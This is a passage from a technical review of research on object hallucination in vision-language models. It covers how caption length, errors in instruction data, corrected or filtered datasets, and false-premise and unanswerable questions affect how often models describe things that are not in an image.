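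Longer descriptions probably explain much of the increase in Hal, which doubled while CHAIR rose by only about a fifth. If each object were independently false at the CHAIR rate, the original model would have to mention about five objects per description to reach its Hal score, and the retrained model about ten. On this rough estimate, the extra objects alone would have raised Hal to about 55%. Chen, Yang and colleagues don't report length or coverage alongside these scores, so it's hard to say more.

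Length can't directly explain the drop on POPE, which asks yes/no questions. But training only on descriptions might make a model worse at these questions for other reasons, and the comparison with LLaVA's own descriptions covers only AMBER.

### Removing the details a model can't see

If details the model can't see cause the problem, removing them from the training captions should help more than removing other details. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a method called KnowAda. A language model turned each caption into questions, and the multimodal model answered each question several times. If more than 20% of the answers to a question were wrong, another language model edited the corresponding detail out of the caption. For example, "three limousines" became "vehicles".

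They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the edited captions, which people had originally written, and used a language model to check each statement in its new descriptions against a reference caption:

| Training captions | Statements that contradict the reference | Reference details covered | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| Without details the model got wrong | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |
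| Without randomly chosen details | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |

Removing random details reduced contradictions nearly as much as choosing the right details to remove. This suggests that most of the benefit came from shorter, simpler captions, although random removal also deletes some of the details that the model can't see. Choosing the right details did preserve slightly more coverage.

Descriptions from PaliGemma, another small model, did not get shorter (62 words before and 65 after), and contradictions fell only from 41.6% to 38.3%. The mismatch may therefore have a real but fairly small effect when length stays about the same, at least for this model and dataset.

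### Learning when to stop

The length of detailed captions may be part of why they cause false statements. A model ends its answer by producing an end token, and after each sentence it can either produce that token or continue. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) studied this decision in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop, while adding a second image or hiding the first 30 tokens of its text made it less likely to. The model seems to compare its text with the image and stop when little is left to describe.

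Standard training can weaken this tendency. If the target description continues after a sentence, the loss penalizes any probability the model gave to stopping there, even if the model has nothing left to describe. As in the desk example, the model then has to fill the remaining text with likely details.

Yue and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer penalizes the model in this way. At each position where the target continues, they left the end token out when they calculated the probability of the correct token $y$:

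$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$. Where the target does end, the loss is unchanged, so the model still learns to stop. After one more pass through LLaVA's instruction data with this loss, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The descriptions shrank from 101 to 76 words, but the share of real objects they mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. Cutting descriptions short, or favoring the end token during generation, either prevented fewer errors or lost more real objects.

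Yue and colleagues also scored training examples by how much they would discourage the model from stopping. They removed the worst 20% and trained the original LLaVA on the rest. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but recall of real objects also fell, from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing the best 20% instead raised the share with a false object to 46.6% and nearly doubled the length of the descriptions, although the average length of the training data hardly changed. The length of training answers may therefore matter less than whether they continue past the point where the model would reasonably stop. However, removing only the worst 10% had no effect on the share of descriptions with a false object.

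### New facts in text models

Researchers often support the mismatch argument with results on text models that learn new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied the share of questions whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned facts.

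Most of the damage came late in training. In the extreme case where all the training facts were unknown to the model, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably answered before if training stopped early. This fell to 55.8% when training continued until the model had learned every example.

The follow-up study *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. Its results suggest that the main cause is new facts interfering with similar stored ones, rather than the model learning to answer whether or not it knows. Training on invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model forget facts about real cities. Invented facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. A general habit of guessing should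 have done similar damage in both cases. Adding a loss term that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2.

Kaplan and colleagues' text result applies less well to images, because they measured whether a model forgets what it knew, and a model has never stored the contents of a new photo. Kang and colleagues' experiment is a closer analogy, because they measured what models do when they don't know the answer.

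### Better captions and better vision

Detailed captions can also help. For *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) took the detailed captions that made up 3.5% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and replaced them with captions that GPT-4V wrote from the images. The 13B model gained 22 points on MME and 1.3 on MMBench, two tests of general ability, and two other models also improved. But these tests don't measure how often a model's descriptions are false. The old captions were also detailed, but text-only GPT-4 wrote them, so the gain may come more from accuracy than detail.

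Chen, Li and colleagues also used 100,000 of GPT-4V's captions to train Share Captioner. Ten volunteers preferred Share Captioner's captions 35% of the time and GPT-4V's 38% of the time, and judged the rest comparable. Yet Share Captioner had a high error rate on HalDec-Bench. That fits the mismatch argument, but the model is also old and writes long descriptions, which could also explain the errors.

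Better vision should reduce the problem. Suppose a sharper encoder could sort the desk photos into two equal groups, one in which 90% have a mouse and one in which 30% do. The model would then falsely mention a mouse in 15% of photos instead of 24% when sampling, and in 5% instead of 40% when always choosing the likelier option. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, raising the image resolution from 112 to 336 pixels reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 79% to 64%, with little change in length or coverage. Sharper input would probably help whatever the cause, so this drop doesn't show that training created the errors. But it suggests that Chen, Yang and colleagues' result for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, may overstate the effect in current models.

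Models also make some false statements about things they can see well enough. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) traces errors mainly to the output layer, which fails to turn accurate visual information into accurate text, and *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) likewise doubts that limited encoder capacity is the main cause. Chen, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images, then asked it directly about each object it had invented. Judging from the change in CHAIR, it correctly answered that the object was absent in about 40% of cases.

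## Errors in instruction data and what correcting them does

Text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction data from captions and bounding boxes, so some of the target answers are wrong. Estimates range from almost no sentences containing errors to about a third, depending on what counts as an error and how researchers check for it.

### How faulty the data are

In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) audited all 158,000 of LLaVA's examples and the 3,500 used to train MiniGPT-4. They extracted the objects, relations and attributes from each sentence and counted the sentences that contained a false one. They checked relations and attributes only for objects that were in the image, so an invented brown dog counts as one error, not two. The table also gives the rates after the correction described below.

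| Dataset | Sentences with a false object | With a false relation | With a false attribute | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 96.1 |
| LLaVA, corrected | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% | 87.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% | 70.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, corrected | 13.3% | 21.7% | 23.8% | 61.8 |

These rates are based on automatic labels. The object labels come from GroundingDINO, a model that locates named objects, and the relation and attribute labels come from BLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. If GroundingDINO misses a small computer mouse, a true sentence about the mouse counts as false. BLIP's score is also imprecise for a claim such as "the bicycle is to the left of the people", since changing "left" to "right" hardly changes the sentence. Either model can also label a false claim as true.

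By contrast, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) found almost no false objects in the caption labels of LLaVA-1.5's training data. Its appendix uses CHAIR to compare those labels with captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for the same images, which contained many false objects.

But CHAIR checks only COCO's 80 object categories, and it checks them against the same labels and captions that GPT-4 used to write LLaVA's descriptions. For those descriptions, CHAIR therefore mostly tests whether GPT-4 added objects that were not in this input. GPT-4 rarely did, as Zhai and colleagues also found.

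The two findings therefore conflict directly only over false objects in COCO's 80 categories. Yu and colleagues also counted objects outside those categories, which may explain part of the gap, but some of their examples fall within them. In one, LLaVA's description of a girl reading in a purple living room mentions a bird "perched near the top of the scene", and the correction deleted it. The bird probably came from a COCO label, which could be a mistake or could refer to a small or ornamental bird that the checking models missed.

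Yu and colleagues rated a sample of 200 examples by hand. The original data scored a total of 371 for accuracy and the corrected data 451. If they used the 0 to 3 scale from their other human ratings, the averages are about 1.9 and 2.3. This suggests that the original data contain real errors, but it doesn't give an error rate. The 28.1% figure for objects is probably too high. GPT-4 probably seldom invented common objects and more often guessed at relations and attributes, because captions and boxes contain little information about them.

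Even an exact error rate for the data would not show what causes a model's mistakes. LLaVA-1.5 named far more COCO objects that were absent from the image than its training captions did, so copying false labels can't explain most of these errors. The data could still cause them through, for example, co-occurrence bias or true details that the model can't see. Researchers have to change the data and retrain the model to find out whether errors in the data matter.

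### Deleting claims that other models don't confirm

Yu and colleagues' correction method relies on the idea that different models tend to disagree about something that isn't in the picture. It has five steps:

1. A parser extracts the objects, attributes and relations from an answer, such as "man next to river".
2. ChatGPT writes a question for each claim, such as "What is the man's proximity to the river?"
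3. Three multimodal models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question from the image.
4. A small language model scores how well each answer agrees with the original claim.
5. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim and smooths the remaining text, without putting anything in its place.

For claim $a_i$ and the answers $a_i^x$ of $m$ models, the average is

$$\text{ConScore}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} B(a_i, a_i^x)$$

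where $B$ is the agreement score. If the three answers score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is about 0.47 and the claim goes.

To choose the threshold, Yu and colleagues corrected the data with several values and trained MiniGPT-4 on each version. The CHAIR figures below are averaged over objects, relations and attributes.

| Threshold | No correction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
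| Average CHAIR | 21.7% | 19.9% | 16.1% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| MME score (general ability) | 1,149 | 1,153 | 1,179 | 1,207 | 1,013 | 739 |

At thresholds above 0.5, the method deletes many true claims, and the model loses general ability without making noticeably fewer false statements. Yu and colleagues chose 0.5 using the same benchmarks as in their main results, so those results may be slightly inflated.

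The three checking models are also less independent than they seem. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both build on BLIP-2's vision components, so all three may miss the same small object and vote against a true claim about it. The method therefore probably removes some true details that weak models can't detect, along with false ones. According to the mismatch argument, removing those true details should also help, so the benefit is harder to attribute to accuracy alone.

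### Putting objects where they rarely occur

Yu and colleagues noticed that false objects in the data were often mentioned alongside things they usually appear with. To weaken these associations, they added counterfactual images, which are photos edited to include an object in a scene where it is rare but plausible.

Their "seesaw" score selects the scene. Let $o$ be an invented object and $o^*$ the object in the same answer that most often appears with it, with $n^*$ joint appearances across all annotations. Another object $o_i$ appears $n_i$ times with $o$ and $m_i$ times with $o^*$. Then

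$$E_i = \frac{n^*}{\max(n_i, 1)} \qquad I_i = \frac{m_i}{n^*} \qquad S_i = E_i \times I_i$$

$E_i$ favors objects that rarely appear with $o$, and $I_i$ favors objects that fit its usual surroundings. (If $n_i$ or $m_i$ is larger than $n^*$, the corresponding factor is 1.)

Suppose an answer invented a microwave next to a refrigerator, and the two appear together in 500 photos. With made-up counts for three other objects, the scores are:

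| Object | Photos with a microwave ($n_i$) | Photos with a refrigerator ($m_i$) | $E_i$ | $I_i$ | $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 400 | 450 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| Cat | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Surfboard | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The cat has the highest score, so the method would add a microwave to a photo of a cat. In cases like these, $n^*$ cancels out and the score is $m_i / \max(n_i, 1)$.

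An object detector confirms that the photo has no microwave. An image generator then produces a microwave, and a language model determines its position and size from the coordinates of the other objects. The new training text is "There is also a microwave in the image."

These additions put microwaves in other scenes without taking any out of kitchens, so they don't change how often a refrigerator appears with a microwave. If they help, it is probably because the usual surroundings no longer predict the microwave, so the model has to learn what one looks like.

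### What models learned from the corrected data

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on different instruction sets and kept the other training settings the same. One of the sets was LRV-Instruction, which includes questions with false premises. Each version then described 500 images that were not in LLaVA's data. The table gives the share of sentences with a false object, relation or attribute, and accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions.

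| Training data | False object | False relation | False attribute | MME score | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 1,149 | 63.2% |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 1,162 | 60.7% |
| LLaVA, corrected | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 1,207 | 68.5% |
| Corrected, with counterfactual images | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% | 1,276 | 71.9% |

A second model, mPLUG-Owl, improved similarly. The share of its sentences with a false object fell from 32.6% to 22.2% with corrected data and to 19.3% with counterfactual images. Its MME score rose from 1,243 to 1,325 and then to 1,417.

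BLIP-2 supplied some of the reference labels for the descriptions and had also helped correct the training data, so the metric may favor the corrected versions. POPE's labels come from people, so the gains there suggest the improvement is real, at least for objects.

GPT-4 also rated MiniGPT-4's descriptions from 1 to 5 for detail and for accuracy. Training on LLaVA's data raised the detail score but lowered the accuracy score, while training on LRV-Instruction had the opposite effect. The data from Yu and colleagues' method gave the highest total. However, under the prompt's scoring rules, longer captions with more content get a higher detail score whether or not the details are true, so this score can't replace a measure of coverage.

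Because only the data differed, the experiment is good evidence that editing the data caused the improvement. It is less clear which part of the edit mattered. The corrected answers are about 9% shorter, and Yu and colleagues didn't train a version with randomly chosen claims deleted. In Yanuka and colleagues' experiment on LLaVA-1.5, random deletion helped almost as much as targeted deletion. However, the threshold results suggest that deletion isn't the whole explanation, since removing many more claims barely lowered CHAIR further.

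Yu and colleagues tested the seesaw score for the counterfactual images by removing each of its two factors in turn. The trained model made more false statements without the rarity factor, and its general performance fell without the plausibility factor. The choice of scene therefore seems to matter, not just the extra data.

### Rewriting answers and explaining them

A model can also rewrite doubtful answers. In *VIGC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on LLaVA's data and had it write questions and answers for about 36,000 new COCO images. To correct an answer, the model generates it again but keeps only the first sentence. It then extracts visual features again, guided by the text so far, and writes the next sentence. This is meant to stop the model from relying more and more on its own text as the answer grows.

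Wang and colleagues added the new descriptions to LLaVA-7B's training data and tested the model on LLaVA's own set of 30 images. The score for detailed descriptions was 75.4 before the addition, 72.7 with uncorrected descriptions and 80.6 with corrected ones. With only 30 such questions, the drop of under three points could easily be chance, but the 7.9-point gap between corrected and uncorrected data is less likely to be. Adding uncorrected conversations still raised the conversation score from 75.1 to 80.9.

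Correction can also make an answer less informative. For a photo of a cat watching television, the original answer describes books around the room and a small bowl. The corrected answer omits these details and spends several sentences on how much cats like moving images, a claim that is hard to disprove from the photo.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, a version of MiniGPT-4 built with this method mentioned a false object in 15.2% of sentences, slightly fewer than the 16.6% for their own best data. So their statement that the counterfactual data gave the fewest false claims on every metric is not quite right.

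In *Reflective Instruction Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept wrong answers in the training data and taught the model why they are wrong. Their dataset, REVERIE, has 115,000 instructions, each with a correct answer and one or more wrong answers that are easy to confuse with it. Google's Gemini wrote most of the answers and an explanation for nearly every one. A text-only Gemini model then compared the explanations for the right and wrong answers and removed examples whose explanations contradicted each other.

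This filter barely changed the average F1 on POPE, which was 83.5% without it and 83.8% with it, although the MME score rose from 1,132 to 1,168. The dataset as a whole raised the original LLaVA's F1 from 71.1% to 83.8%. Most of that gain remained when Zhang and colleagues trained on the same questions and answers without the explanations, which gave an average of about 82.8%. The F1 of LLaVA-1.5, which had been trained on many more short-answer questions, fell from 86.6% to 86.4%.

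### Descriptions spoken by people

Another option is to collect better descriptions in the first place. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues asked people to describe images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. People who type tend to mention only a few prominent things, and they can paste in text from a model, whereas a recording shows that a person described the image. A language model turned the transcripts into captions that average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO. The collection covers 712,000 images, and Clark and colleagues still used it to train Molmo2 in 2026.

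Deitke and colleagues compared training data with an F1 score for captions:

| Training captions | Caption F1 | Average on 11 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| People's, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| People's, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o's, for the same 712,000 images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| ShareGPT4V and a GPT-4o version, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |

Captions written by people worked far better than the older model-written set, even with a similar number of images. But GPT-4o's captions for the same photos did about as well as people's, and human judges slightly preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's. By 2024, the choice and variety of images may have mattered more than whether a person or a model described them. A higher F1 score can mean either that a model made fewer false statements or that it mentioned more true things.

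### Choosing which examples to keep

Filtering removes whole examples instead of editing them. In *Evian*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test with known errors. They combined 50,000 examples that an earlier filter had selected as good with 250,000 that a language model had rewritten to include a mistake, such as a wrong color, an invented object, a false fact or a hasty conclusion.

Their filter splits each answer into visual description, inference and factual claims. A small multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then scores the three parts from 1 to 5 for consistency with the image, logic and factual accuracy. Given one random good example and one damaged one, the average score ranks them correctly 86% of the time. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on different selections:

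| Training data | POPE score | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 examples | 78.2 | 63.8 |
| Random 10,000 | 75.5 | 63.2 |
| Best 10,000 by a single overall score from the same model | 78.3 | 66.3 |
| Best 10,000 by all three scores | 79.9 | 70.2 |
| Best 10,000 by consistency with the image only | 68.6 | 65.4 |

The last row is surprising because the filter that checked only for visual errors produced the worst POPE score. Jia and colleagues conclude that this check alone lets subtle false statements through. Another possible reason is that it doesn't penalize omissions, so a bland answer that claims almost nothing can get full marks. An answer with no inference or factual claim gets only 2 out of 5 on each of the other two scores. The full filter therefore rewards richer answers as well as correct ones, so its advantage may not come entirely from removing errors.

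The result for all 300,000 examples overstates how much filtering helps with ordinary data, because Jia and colleagues had deliberately damaged five sixths of the pool. On the original data, 10,000 selected examples only roughly matched the full set. The researchers also warn that a model used as an auditor can pass on its own blind spots.

Selecting training examples can raise POPE scores even if no answers are checked. *OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) selects examples using only the image and the instruction. It groups examples by similarity, trains a small classifier to recognize the groups, and keeps a varied selection of the examples the classifier labels with the least confidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on 15% of its image data chosen this way had a POPE accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.2% for the full data and 85.0% for a random 15%. An improvement after filtering therefore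 does not prove that the removed examples were false.

Training on a smaller subset did not improve results for every dataset. With 180,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, POPE accuracy fell from 75.4% when training on all the data to 67.6% with the selected 15% and 60.2% with a random 15%.

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned newer models on LLaVA's data. Qwen3-VL-8B's POPE accuracy was almost the same with the selected 15% (88.9%) as with the full data (88.5%). On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, it scored 85.8 with the selected 15%, 69.7 with a random 15% and 66.0 with the full data. Most of these older examples seem to add little to a current model's ability to tell which objects are present, and training on all of them may make it worse at reading text in images.

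## Training on questions whose premise is false or that cannot be answered

In early instruction data, nearly every example affirms whatever the question mentions, and correcting wrong answers doesn't change this. Liu, Lin and colleagues designed LRV-Instruction (2023) to fix the problem by adding negative instructions, where the right answer denies or corrects something. Other datasets add questions that can't be answered from the image, to train models to respond that the answer is unknown.

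### What LRV-Instruction contains

Text-only GPT-4 wrote more than 400,000 instructions and answers for LRV-Instruction. They cover 16 kinds of task, including captioning, judging image quality and answering multiple-choice questions. The main image source is Visual Genome, a photo collection in which people described many regions of each picture. For a typical photo, GPT-4 received the positions, sizes and captions of about 21 regions, which gave it more detail than the captions and object boxes used to generate LLaVA's data. Liu, Lin and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep answers under 30 words to reduce the chance of unrelated details. They also used charts and news photos that already had captions.

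For the negative examples for the photos, GPT-4 wrote misleading instructions and a reason why each one didn't fit the image. The reason became the target answer. For charts and news photos, GPT-4 changed names, events or other key words in the caption. The examples below come from a photo of a surfer and from a chart, with the target answers shortened.

| Kind of negative | Instruction | Target answer |
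|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent object | "Could you please zoom in on the red bird sitting on the surfboard?" | There is no bird. |
| Real object, wrong attribute | "Did you spot the surfer's pink board riding the wave?" | The board is white. |
| Altered knowledge | A question about whether the chart shows influenza cases in France | No, it shows COVID-19 cases in Japan. |

Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found that 91% of the instructions suited the image and 85% of the answers were acceptable. If the sample is representative, about 60,000 target answers are faulty.

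As the surfer examples show, some of the faults arose because GPT-4 couldn't see the photo and treated anything missing from the region captions as missing from the image. It wrote that the captions contained no information about a beach, although one of them mentions a wave breaking on the shore. It also rejected the suggestion that the surfer was doing a complex trick, because a caption said only that his arms were up for balance. The captions don't show whether he was doing one, so the suggestion may well be true.

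### Results of training on it

Liu, Lin and colleagues trained two models on the dataset. For mPLUG-Owl, they swapped LRV-Instruction for the LLaVA data in its original training mix. They then used MME, which asks yes/no questions about images, and reported accuracy separately by the correct answer:

| Model | Correct answer is "yes" | Correct answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 53% | 54% |
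| MiniGPT-4, trained on LRV-Instruction | 58% | 68% |
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 62% | 55% |
| mPLUG-Owl, trained on LRV-Instruction | 69% | 78% |

The gains on POPE were uneven. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 52% to 86% on the random set and from 57% to 73% on the popular set, but only from 60% to 65% on the adversarial set, which tests for co-occurrence bias. (The original model's scores improve as the sets get harder, which is the reverse of the usual pattern, so some of them may be wrong.)

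In GAVIE, where GPT-4 grades the answers, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy score rose from 4.2 to 8.9 out of 10 for nonexistent objects, from 2.5 to 6.5 for wrong attributes and from 2.6 to 6.3 for altered knowledge. Wrong attributes probably remained harder than nonexistent objects because detecting them requires a close look at the object, whereas the general scene is often enough to rule out a nonexistent one.

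### How many negatives to include

Liu, Lin and colleagues also varied the mix of positive and negative examples. They had the model answer only "yes" or "no" and measured its accuracy on their own test set.

| Positive to negative examples | Right on positives | Right on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | about 100% | almost none |
| 2 to 1 | 95% | about half |
| 1 to 1 | 92% | over 80% |
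| 1 to 2 | 87% | over 80% |
| All negative | 10% | over 90% |

The first and last rows match what we would expect from the training loss. If "yes" is always the right answer in training, a model can reach a low loss by saying "yes" without using the image. A one-to-one mix of positives and negatives gave the best balance. Using two negatives for every positive lowered performance on positives by five points for little gain.

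That ratio may not be best for a model in use. When the image gives no clue, the loss pushes a model to answer "yes" at the rate in its training data. People asking about their own photos mostly mention things that are there, so a model trained on equal numbers of true and false premises could dispute too many true ones, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### Better perception or fewer yeses

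A model can do better on negative questions by telling true claims from false ones more reliably, or just by saying "yes" less often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Let $Y_p$ be the share of present objects to which a model says yes, and $Y_a$ the share of absent objects to which it says yes. Then

$$d' = z(Y_p) - z(Y_a)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Guessing gives a $d'$ of zero.

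Suppose a model says yes when asked about 84% of present objects and 50% of absent ones, and training changes these figures to 50% and 16%. The model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones, since $d'$ is 1 both before and after, and it now denies half of the objects that are there. The two-thirds drop in false yeses would still look like a large reduction in hallucination.

By this measure, training on LRV-Instruction improved the models' discrimination as well as shifting their answers. On MME, $d'$ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 for mPLUG-Owl and from 0.2 to 0.7 for MiniGPT-4. In the ratio experiment, it was at least 2.2 for the one-to-one mix. Because the vision encoders stayed frozen, the models received no more visual information than before and can at most have learned to use it better.

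One other possible explanation is that the models learned the answer format. MiniGPT-4's score on MME's translation questions rose from 0 to 77.5. Each MME score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so random guessing gives about 50 + 25 = 75. MiniGPT-4 therefore seems to have learned to answer "yes" or "no" without learning to judge translations.

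A model could also learn to recognize negatives by their wording. The negatives in the dataset's own test set come from the same GPT-4 prompts as those in the training set, and GPT-4 may phrase misleading instructions in a recognizable way. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions with the image removed or swapped. If the model still tells positives from negatives, it is relying on the text.

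HallusionBench offers a partial check because it asks the same question about original and edited images, and the edit can change the right answer. The LRV-trained model was right on 88% of questions whose answer is "yes" and 47% of those whose answer is "no", while LLaVA-1.5 was right on 92% and 15%. Sensitivity ($d'$), which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question, was therefore about 1.1 for the LRV-trained model and 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5, although the models also differ in other ways.

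POPE results are harder to read, because papers often report only accuracy $A$ and $F_1$. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so both rates can be recovered:

$$Y_p = \frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1} \qquad Y_a = Y_p - (2A-1)$$

On the adversarial set, the LRV-trained mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 65% and an F1 of 73%. It therefore said yes to about 95% of the objects that were present and about 65% of those that were absent. After training on negative instructions, it still tended to say yes to absent objects that would fit the scene.

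### Negatives aimed at a model's own errors

The nonexistent objects GPT-4 includes in training questions may not be the ones a given model tends to hallucinate. Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, had MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl describe 2,000 COCO images. MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often hallucinated people and cars. The researchers then compared each model's 20 most common hallucinated objects with the 20 most common nonexistent objects in LRV-Instruction. Only 40% matched for MiniGPT-4 and 20% for mPLUG-Owl. For one indoor scene, GPT-4 had written a question about a giraffe, which few models would hallucinate there anyway.

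Hu and colleagues built training data from each model's own descriptions. A language model listed the objects and attributes in a description, and GroundingDINO searched the image for each one. Objects it didn't find became negative questions, such as "Is there a cloud in the image?", and objects it found became positive ones. Other templates covered attributes, positions and relations.

The table shows MiniGPT-4's results on POPE's adversarial set, calculated from the published accuracy and F1:

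| Training | Says yes to present objects | Says yes to absent objects | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 79% | 0.1 |
| LRV-Instruction | 59% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Targeted data | 84% | 37% | 1.3 |

Training on LRV-Instruction made MiniGPT-4 better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, but also much more likely to deny that present objects were there. Training on the targeted data improved the distinction further without that side effect. AMBER's existence questions are all about absent objects, and the original model answered 57% of them correctly, compared with 62% after LRV-Instruction and 89% after the targeted data.

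The results for mPLUG-Owl are less impressive. Its average F1 on POPE was 61% after training on LRV-Instruction and 70% after training on targeted data, but on the adversarial set its ability to distinguish present from absent objects was nearly the same ($d'$ of 0.6 and 0.7). There, the model trained on targeted data mainly answered yes more often, for 73% of present objects and 46% of absent ones, compared with 45% and 22% for the model trained on LRV-Instruction.

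The targeted data also had two advantages unrelated to targeting. They used COCO images, as POPE does, and their questions were worded almost like POPE's. Hu and colleagues removed the first advantage by writing 2,000 targeted examples for images from LRV-Instruction and comparing them with 2,000 of the original examples. The targeted examples still did better, but the similar wording may have contributed.

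### Questions that take a false object for granted

A model may correctly deny that an object is present and still accept a question that assumes it is there. *When Prompts Override Vision* tested models on the same kind of absent object with both types of question. For a photo of a baseball game, one question was whether the image contained a baseball cap, and another was what logo appeared on the batter's cap. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied 59% of absent objects when asked directly, but rejected the false premise only 6% of the time. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 85% and 58%.

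Training that makes descriptions more faithful doesn't necessarily help a model reject false premises. With SENTINEL, an earlier method, the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 53% to 9%, but the model still rejected only 5% of false premises.

The same researchers then trained models on such questions with DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of single target answers. Their 20,000 examples included questions with true premises as well as false ones. They tested the results on CP-Bench, which also has both:

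| Model | Accepts true premises, before and after | Accepts false premises, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100%, 72% | 99%, 26% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88%, 70% | 81%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82%, 76% | 71%, 48% |

All three models became much better at telling true premises from false ones. For Qwen2-VL, $d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. But the trained models also disputed 24% to 30% of the true premises, and LLaVA-1.5 recognized only 84% of present objects when asked directly, down from 95%. The researchers consider this a good trade-off where false claims are more harmful than missed objects. For someone asking ordinary questions about a photo, wrongly disputing one in four true premises would be a serious fault.

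A gain without that cost is possible, though the clearest example is small. In *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a multimodal model picked out a true premise in an image, such as a color, a spatial relation or someone's mood, and wrote a short caption around it. A language model then wrote a question that either kept the premise or replaced it with a false one. The premises fall into 13 types. Li, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples with written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

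Overall accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. The published precision figures imply that the model identified about 70% of false premises, up from 64%, and wrongly flagged about 11% of true ones, down from 12%. All the tested models did best on premises about logic or common sense, perhaps because a language model can detect some implausible premises from the text alone.

### How researchers build unanswerable questions

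One way to produce training data is to pair questions that the image can't answer with refusals. *Drawing the Line* (2024) uses a fixed list of refusals, such as "Sorry, I don't know the answer to that." It also distinguishes the limits of the input from the limits of the model. A person may be able to see a detail that the model can't, so the right training answer can depend on the model.

Another approach turns answerable questions into unanswerable ones. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this in four ways with multiple-choice questions from GQA, a question-answering dataset. They paired a question with a different image, asked about an absent object, added a false premise, or removed the correct answer from the options. They used these examples to find internal features linked to abstaining, and strengthened those features without retraining the model. The method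 worked better for mismatched questions and images than for missing answer options, so a model that learns to abstain in one situation may not do so in another.

In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) had four strong multimodal models write new questions of four types. Some, such as why elephants have gathered by the water, need outside context. Others contain a false premise, call for a subjective judgment, or refer vaguely to "the thing". Zhu and colleagues kept the questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, leaving 12,158 questions about 2,334 images.

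Zhu and colleagues tested 28 models, which refused only 21.3% of these questions on average. The figure is lower than it would be for a random set of unanswerable questions, because they selected ones that strong models failed to refuse. It also depends on what counts as the right response. About a third of the questions are subjective, and it's debatable whether a model should refuse to say, for example, what mood a scene evokes.

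### What models learn from refusal examples

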